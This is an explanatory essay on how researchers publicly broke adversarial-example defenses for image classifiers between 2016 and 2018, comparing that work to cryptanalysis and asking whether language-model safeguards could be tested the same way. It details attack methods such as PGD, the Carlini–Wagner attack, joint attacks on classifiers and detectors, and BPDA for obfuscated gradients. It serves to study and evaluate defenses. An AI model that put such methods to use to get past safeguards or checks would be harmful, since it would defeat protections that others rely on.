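# The public breaking of adversarial-example defenses, and whether alignment methods can be tested the same way

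## Adversarial examples, threat models and the practice of cryptanalysis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes the brightness of each pixel by a carefully chosen amount, too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the picture correctly now labels it "ostrich", for example. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and within a few years many of them were publishing defenses, which were changes to a model or its training that were supposed to make it resist such inputs. Most of the defenses did not work. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers, including Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, publicly showed how to defeat published defenses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues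 (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turned out to be incorrect.

The nearest precedent for publicly breaking these defenses is cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat ciphers, usually ones designed by someone else. Developers of language models now have a related problem. They add safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful output or obeying planted instructions, and they work on alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend or to check that it does. It would be useful if outsiders could attack the claims made for these safeguards and methods as productively as they attacked the claims about image classifiers. Whether they can depends a good deal on what made the earlier attacks possible, starting with the mathematics.

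### Classifiers and the discovery of 2013

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns a score for each category. The highest-scoring category becomes the label. Researchers tested many of the defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The scores depend on the network's weights $\theta$, numbers that the developer adjusts during training to reduce a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it doesn't. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. To train the network, the developer computes the gradient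 of the loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights slightly the opposite way, and repeats.

An attacker can run the same machinery in reverse, holding the weights fixed and moving the pixels so that the loss goes up.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed the search as an optimization problem: given an image and a wrong label, find the smallest change that makes the network output that label while every pixel stays in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimizer, and they succeeded on every sample they tried, on every network they studied. (The ostriches are theirs. They picked photographs at random and made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, give all of them that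 label.)

Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the images, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker also does not always need access to the target network. Digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat larger random noise caused the smaller network no errors.

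The second discovery paper came out of computer security, where people already assumed an opponent. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on a classifier that separates malicious files from legitimate ones with a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious. The attacker lowers $g(x)$ by gradient descent and, whenever the altered file is further than a distance $d_{\max}$ from the original, moves it back to that distance. Biggio and colleagues first altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7", then attacked detectors of malware in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords, and the attacker could only add them, because deleting content from a PDF tends to corrupt it. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who knew only the type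 of classifier and the features did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labeled.

In that paper, the neural networks seemed much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the malicious file toward known legitimate ones, the descent moved again and evasion became much easier. So files that would fool the networks already existed, but the first attack had failed to reach them. Researchers later called this gradient masking, and it accounts for a large part of what went wrong with defenses.

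### Why tiny changes add up

Early explanations attributed the large effect of invisible changes to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity is enough to cause the effect if the input has many dimensions.

Take the simplest classifier there is, a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image:

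$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i$$

Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.031. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.031 to each pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts 0.031 from each one with a negative weight. Each change adds only $0.031 \times 0.01 = 0.00031$ to the score, but all 3,072 together add about 0.95. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount. If the classifier outputs "cat" for scores above zero, an image that scored +0.9 now scores −0.05 and is no longer classified as a cat.

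If the signs are random instead of chosen, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness. In general, for $n$ inputs, an average weight size $m$ and a maximum change $\epsilon$, the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even when the maximum change to each pixel stays the same.

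Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Their perturbation, with a maximum change of 0.25, raised the error rate to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, of course, but their designers build them to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train, and so a linear attack ought to carry over. It did. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

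$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This single step reliably fooled a wide variety of models. One can doubt that linearity is the whole explanation, and the attack works regardless.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which sets out the goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker that a defense claims to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argued that even researchers with no interest in security should provide one, because without it a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, an attacker without limits could replace the photograph with a different one or tamper with the network's weights.

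The goal may be any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, which is harder). The powers, in nearly all of this literature, come down to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change to the input that the threat model allows, together with a way of measuring change. Two measures dominate. For a change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

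Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, the attacker can change every pixel value, but none by more than 0.031, which is about 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can spread it across many pixel values or concentrate it in a few. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, the attacker can change two pixel values from 0 to 1, which would exceed the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The $\ell_\infty$ attack in the worked example has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7, so it would exceed this $\ell_2$ budget. A defense can therefore withstand attacks under one budget and fail under the other.

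Real attackers have no reason to stay within either budget, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the setting is "highly limited". They defended it as precise enough to support careful work, and added that a model failing against these small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. The test can therefore give good evidence that a model is vulnerable in the real world, but little evidence that it is robust.

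The last part of the threat model is the attacker's knowledge. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, sometimes only a limited number of times. Most of the defenses that researchers later broke were claimed to work in the white-box setting.

Once the threat model is fixed, researchers can score a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack within the budget. If a network labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attacker finds adversarial examples for 9,000 of those, its robust accuracy is 5%. Robustness depends on the worst change within the budget, but for all but small networks, researchers usually can't search every change. Instead, they run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly.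 The attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the true robust accuracy is at most the measured one. A weak attack on a useless defense can therefore produce the same high score as a strong attack on a good defense.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack available to anyone who relies on gradients. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

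$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
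4. Project the result back into the allowed region. This is the operation $\Pi$, and here it amounts to clipping. If a pixel value was 0.500 in the original and the steps have carried it to 0.534, it goes back to 0.531.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then check whether the label is wrong. If it isn't, start again from another random point.

The attack is called gradient descent even though it increases the loss, because it minimizes the negative of the loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations of gradient descent.

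PGD is a simple search, and the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so in principle it could keep climbing the wrong ones. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images, and found that the peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better, and compared this attacker with the one that modern cryptographers assume, whose computing time has a polynomial bound. But the cryptographer's attacker may use any method that fits within that time, whereas theirs needs gradients that point toward higher loss. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that their own networks provided such gradients, but a new defense might well remove them, as the flat regions in the PDF detectors already had.

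### Adaptive attacks and breaks

When PGD fails against a new defense, either the adversarial examples are gone or PGD can no longer find them. To tell which, somebody has to study the defense and build an attack for it. An attack is adaptive if its author designs it after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. Often this means writing a new loss function, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues regarded as the key component in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Running an existing attack with its default settings doesn't count, however strong the attack is, because its designers tuned it to earlier defenses.

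A defense is broken when someone shows that it fails to meet its designers' claim within the threat model they specified. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a defense whose designers claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of size up to 1.5. Someone who finds adversarial examples with a small $\ell_\infty$ size has learned something useful about this defense but hasn't broken it, since the designers never promised anything about $\ell_\infty$. Because attackers must stay within the stated threat model, designers can't dismiss a break as unfair.

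An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method can, as Athalye and colleagues noted. Ordinary testing is close to useless for showing this. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but an adversary searching for the failure may find it quickly. Without a mathematical proof, the only evidence for a defense is that capable people tried hard to break it and couldn't, so the strength of the evidence depends on who tried and for how long.

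### How cryptographers vet a cipher

Cryptographers have had this problem for much longer. Encrypting a file and decrypting it again shows that an encryption program works, but *Security in the Real World*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, points out that no amount of such functional testing shows whether the program is secure.

Part of their answer goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, designers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except the key, a secret value that users can change at will. They do so because cipher systems fall into enemy hands sooner or later, as the textbook *Invitation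 to Cybersecurity* explains, and a key is much easier to replace than a system. A designer who doesn't depend on keeping the system secret can also publish it and let strangers attack it.

White-box evaluation applies the same principle to classifiers, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly invoked Kerckhoffs. They allowed a defense to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A defense can therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector by subtraction. Most defenses have nothing resembling a key, so the network has to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it.

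The other part of the answer concerns who does the testing. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) told amateur cipher designers that anyone, including the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and he saw those years of analysis as the only way to show that a designer had done so. Cory Doctorow named this observation Schneier's law in 2004, though it predates Schneier. In a 2011 post, *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quoted Charles Babbage making a similar complaint in 1864. He also described the mistake more exactly, saying that designers treat their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable.

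In practice, cryptographers vet ciphers through publication and reputation. A designer describes the cipher in standard notation, shows why each major known attack fails against it, and publishes it. Other cryptographers attack it if it looks worth their time. According to Schneier, that means a design from someone they respect, one in wide use, or one from the academic literature, including entries to a cipher competition. Newcomers earn that respect by publishing breaks of other people's ciphers. Schneier attributed the strength of Twofish, which he helped design, to the more than 1,000 hours its team spent attacking it.

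A little outside review can be worse than none. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, broke the repaired version in two days, and then broke a third version. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis that the contract paid for. The client then had a cipher with no obvious flaws and a written analysis to show buyers, but no good reason to believe the cipher was secure. Schneier wrote that the same cycle of breaking and fixing had produced most of the good systems in use. It worked for those systems because the review was public and went on for years. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, had been publicly reviewed for two decades.

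Reviewers for a machine-learning conference have a few months with a paper and do not normally attack the defense it proposes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack in their original evaluation. Most authors had shown that attacks designed for other defenses failed against theirs, which is an even weaker test than the one Schneier warned about. A few outsiders then began to supply the missing attacks. Did this give machine learning a working equivalent of cryptanalysis, one that changed which defenses people proposed and believed, or only a few people who were very good at breaking defenses?

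## The first breaks: defensive distillation and ten detection methods, 2016–2017

In late 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation, a way of training a network that cut the success rate of a strong attack from 95.89% to 0.45% (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, 2015). Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner made a few small changes to the same attack and raised its success rate back to 96.4% (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). Both results are for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

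### Training at high temperature

The last step in most classifiers, the softmax function, turns the raw score for each category, its logit $z_i$, into a probability:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. With two categories and logits of 5 and 0, the first category gets a probability of 0.993 at $T = 1$ and 0.512 at $T = 100$.

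Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to copy its output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used it instead to try to make networks more robust, and kept both networks the same size.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it outputs.
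3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The probabilities carry more information than a label alone. If the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the second network can learn that the two digits look alike, and should fit that image less tightly. Papernot and colleagues also calculated that, for given logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but wrote that this needed further analysis.

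They tested the defense with their own attack. The attack uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and changes them strongly, a few at a time, until the network outputs a chosen wrong label or more than 112 values have been changed. On CIFAR-10, distillation at $T = 100$ cut the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images.

After defensive distillation, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 before. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother and that attackers would need larger changes. They wrote that even if an attacker knew about the defense, "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

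### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner found a more mundane explanation. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature of 100. The network is still trained to match confident labels, so its logits grow about 100 times larger. On average, the sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. After training, the temperature goes back to 1, so the softmax no longer scales these larger logits down.

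Suppose there are two categories and one logit is 500 above the other. At $T = 100$, the less likely category gets a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. At $T = 1$ it gets $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers used in these experiments can't represent anything that close to zero, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to 0. Gradient-based attacks then stall, as the first one did on the neural networks that detected PDF malware. But dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is largest, so the distilled network gives every image the same label at either temperature, and returning the temperature to 1 doesn't remove any adversarial examples.

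Carlini and Wagner recovered the gradients by first dividing the logits by $T$ again. With this and a couple of minor changes, the attack altered 36 pixels on average on the distilled network. It did slightly worse on an ordinary network, succeeding 86% of the time with 45 pixels, but they warned that the comparison wasn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that distillation also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 88% to under 1.5%. The two results are compatible because Papernot and McDaniel ran an existing attack unchanged. Dividing the logits by $T$ does not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner later admitted that they couldn't explain why, but an attacker can use a different method.

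### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month after their first break, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a new attack that worked on distilled and ordinary networks alike. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label $t$. In its $\ell_2$ version, it minimizes

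$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target class's logit with the highest of the other logits. If the target's logit is 3 lower, $f$ is 3, and $f$ falls to zero when the two are equal. With $\kappa = 0$, raising the target's logit beyond that point doesn't reduce $f$ any further. With a larger $\kappa$, $f$ keeps falling until the target leads by $\kappa$, so the attack produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

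Because $f$ uses logits, it avoids the rounding problem in the softmax and makes the constant $c$, which balances the two terms, much easier to choose. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$, and cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended, performed worst. Its gradient averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the distance term has almost no effect. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so a single value of $c$ can work throughout.

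The attack finds that value by binary search, trying a smaller $c$ after each success and a larger one after each failure. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values per image in their comparison, with 10,000 optimization steps for each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and let the optimizer choose $w_i$ freely. They also built versions of the attack for the $\ell_\infty$ measure and for the number of pixels changed.

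All three versions found an adversarial example for every image they tried, with or without distillation. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was, so the size of the changes matters more. These are the averages for a randomly chosen target label, with distillation at $T = 100$:

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
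|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner called the benefit of distillation marginal. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $\ell_2$ change nearly doubled to 0.60, but this is still smaller than the change from turning one pixel value from 0 to 1. Papernot and colleagues had mainly defended distillation by the number of values an attack had to change, with a limit of 112, and by that measure distillation added two or three pixels. Raising the temperature made no difference either. Between $T = 1$ and $T = 100$, the correlation between temperature and the average size of the change was −0.05, whereas the older attack had become steadily less successful as the temperature rose.

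Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a large $\kappa$ and ran the resulting images through the distilled one. At $\kappa = 40$, practically all of them fooled it too. Researchers call this transfer, and Carlini and Wagner recommended it as a test for any new defense because it works even when the defense blocks gradients completely. Papernot later revised defensive distillation in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which addressed the numerical instabilities, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

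### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups were no longer trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took the first seven papers of this kind, which proposed ten detectors between them, and attacked them all. They considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and just attacks the classifier.
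- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, as in the white-box setting.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and how its designers trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and relies on transfer.

Carlini and Wagner measured the average $\ell_2$ change the attack needed, without setting a fixed limit on it, and looked at whether a person could see the change. Without a detector, the average on MNIST was 2.05. In the table, a false alarm is a natural image that the detector flags. Principal components are the directions in which a dataset varies most.

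| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always succeeds; average change 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network trained on adversarial examples | Catches 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always succeeds; average change 2.31 on MNIST |
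| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; average change rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST |
| Classifier restricted to the main principal components | No separate result | Needs a smaller change than for an ordinary convolutional network (MNIST) |
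| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms; 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10 | No tailored attack needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails on both | No tailored attack needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer's values | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; average change 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; average change 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
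| Blurring the image | Stops 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples | Succeeds with no increase in average change |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detection methods to be significantly less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. For example, Xin Li and Fuxin Li had reported that the first stage of their inner-layer detector caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. In the new test, it caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms. The full detector chains several stages and rejects an image if any of them flags it, so the false alarms add up, reaching 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The original test used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so the results aren't quite comparable. Carlini and Wagner argued that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, but they did not test the detector on ImageNet.

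The detector that Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached to the inner layers allows a cleaner comparison, because its designers also made their claim for CIFAR-10. It caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks, and Carlini and Wagner reproduced that figure. When they used their own attack without trying to evade the detector, it caught 81%, with 28% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner had found the detector very hard to train, so a better-trained version might do somewhat better against this attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could get past it with changes that were still invisible.

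### One loss for the classifier and the detector

To get past a detector, the attacker has to fool two networks with one image. Carlini and Wagner did this by combining them into a single classifier with one extra category. Suppose the original classifier has $N$ categories with logits $z_i(x)$, and the detector outputs a score $d(x)$ that is positive for images it flags. The combined logits are

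$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{for } i \le N \\ (d(x)+1)\cdot \max_j z_j(x) & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the highest original logit is 10 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra category's logit is 15, so the combined classifier labels the image "adversarial". If the score is −0.5, the extra category's logit is 5 and the original label stands. The attacker then runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on $G$, with one of the original categories as the target. Any image that $G$ assigns to the target category has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Because $G$ is mostly linear, the binary search can find a suitable $c$. This attack defeated Metzen's detector and the separate network trained on adversarial examples.

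It didn't work on the dropout detector, which Reuben Feinman and colleagues had designed. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector runs the image through many randomly thinned versions of the classifier and flags it if their outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner put this variation into $G$, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The variation depends on probabilities instead of logits, so once again no single $c$ worked. They then dropped the combined function, fixed a number of thinned networks $j = 1, \dots, K$, and minimized the sum of their ordinary losses:

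$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j(x')$$

An attack that made nearly all the thinned networks give the same wrong label left little variation to detect, and it succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first adaptive attack, they would have reported that the defense partly worked. On CIFAR-10, dropout still made the attack harder than any other detector did, increasing the necessary change to the image about fivefold. They considered it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

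Several detectors worked on MNIST because of properties specific to that dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples differ from natural images in their last principal components, which account for almost none of the variation in natural images. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST because the digits are centered. The attack had left faint gray there. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference disappeared. The density detector, also by Feinman and colleagues, flags images whose values in the last hidden layer are unusual for their label, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the original images.

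### Combining weak defenses

If three detectors each miss 10% of adversarial examples, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But an attacker can search for an image that all three miss, so the misses need not be independent. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested how much combining defenses helps.

One defense that He and colleagues attacked was feature squeezing, which runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer color levels and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Xu and colleagues, who designed it, had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on existing attacks. He and colleagues first attacked the smoothing and the color reduction separately. They treated the smoothing filter as one more layer of the network, and the attack then needed an average change of 1.29 on MNIST, compared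 with 1.38 without any defense. Color reduction is harder to attack because rounding leaves no useful gradient, so they ran the attack on the unrounded image, checked after every step whether the rounded version also fooled the classifier, and restarted from random points. This worked for every CIFAR-10 image they tried, though the average change rose from 0.214 to 0.945.

The full detector was not much stronger than color reduction alone. He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently, and fooled all three with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool the strongest one alone. They suggested this may be because adversarial examples that beat one defense often transfer to others. They started with only 100 images per data set and removed the misclassified ones, but their attacks on the squeezing methods almost never failed. *ATHENA*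 (2020) still proposed combining weak defenses, using a larger and more diverse set.

### Outsiders re-running other people's defenses

Carlini and Wagner retested other people's published defenses under stronger attacks and reported the failures together so that readers could compare them, which had rarely been done in machine learning. The designers of seven of the ten detectors hadn't released their code, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them, so the two had to rebuild those detectors from the papers. A rebuilt defense may differ from the original, which gives its designers grounds to dispute the result. Carlini and Wagner discussed the defenses with several of the designers and released their own attack code so that anyone could check the breaks or try the attack on other defenses.

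They also recommended that designers use a strong iterative attack, show that the defense holds against an attacker who knows how it works, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and release their code. Most of the papers they had examined did none of this. Very few people were breaking defenses at this point, however. Everyone who wrote these four attack papers was at Berkeley, and Carlini worked on all four.

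Some designers began using the new attack. By mid-2017, Xu and colleagues had tested a simplified version of feature squeezing against several Carlini–Wagner attacks and reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. But they had not adapted the attacks to their detector.

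## The nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with a strong iterative attack such as PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, and several defenses appeared to survive. To find out why, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses that claimed white-box security at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. They found that seven had made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, another major machine-learning conference.

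### Which defenses they attacked

Athalye and colleagues included every accepted paper whose defense claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Such a rule keeps attackers from choosing only easy targets. It excluded two papers with proven security guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Their one debatable inclusion was a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Its designers said they hadn't meant it as a defense, but they had argued in their paper that it detected adversarial examples and was hard to evade.

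The attacker in these tests had white-box access and knew the probabilities of any random choices the defense made, but not their outcomes. An attack could produce any wrong label on every data set except ImageNet. There it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, because mistaking one breed of dog for another is not a serious failure.

| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Data set and budget | Accuracy under attack |
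|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| LID | Detects images with unusual neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, smallest $\ell_2$ budget in the original paper | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Randomly switches off neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
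| Random resizing and padding | Randomly changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable ones | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing | MNIST, 0.005 per pixel ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
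| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made against an earlier network | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

Budgets are $\ell_\infty$ unless marked otherwise. Thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives the result for each defense alone.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the last two defenses, but a defense can survive this kind of test because its designers claimed little. The claim for one of the two, cascade adversarial training, was very modest. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

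### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradient masking, which had stalled the first attack on the PDF malware detectors, can arise during training, for example if a network learns weights that make its gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way designers build a defense, and described three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The cause may be an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical error. Sometimes every step has a derivative, but following the gradient still doesn't increase the loss overall.
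- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next one.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the derivatives of the steps multiply. If 100 steps each have a derivative of 0.5, the product is about $10^{-30}$. If each has a derivative of 2, it is about $10^{30}$. The attacker can't use either.

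In his talk on the paper, Carlini (2018) addressed the objection that obfuscated gradients were just gradient masking, which researchers already knew to be an incomplete defense. He replied that, in that case, seven of the nine ICLR defenses wouldn't have relied on it. Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking by the paper's definition, so his reply is about how badly people recognized the problem.

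### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before classifying the image. It turns both 0.53 and 0.54 into 0.5, so a small change has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get its output, but uses a smooth stand-in for the rounding step when computing the gradient.

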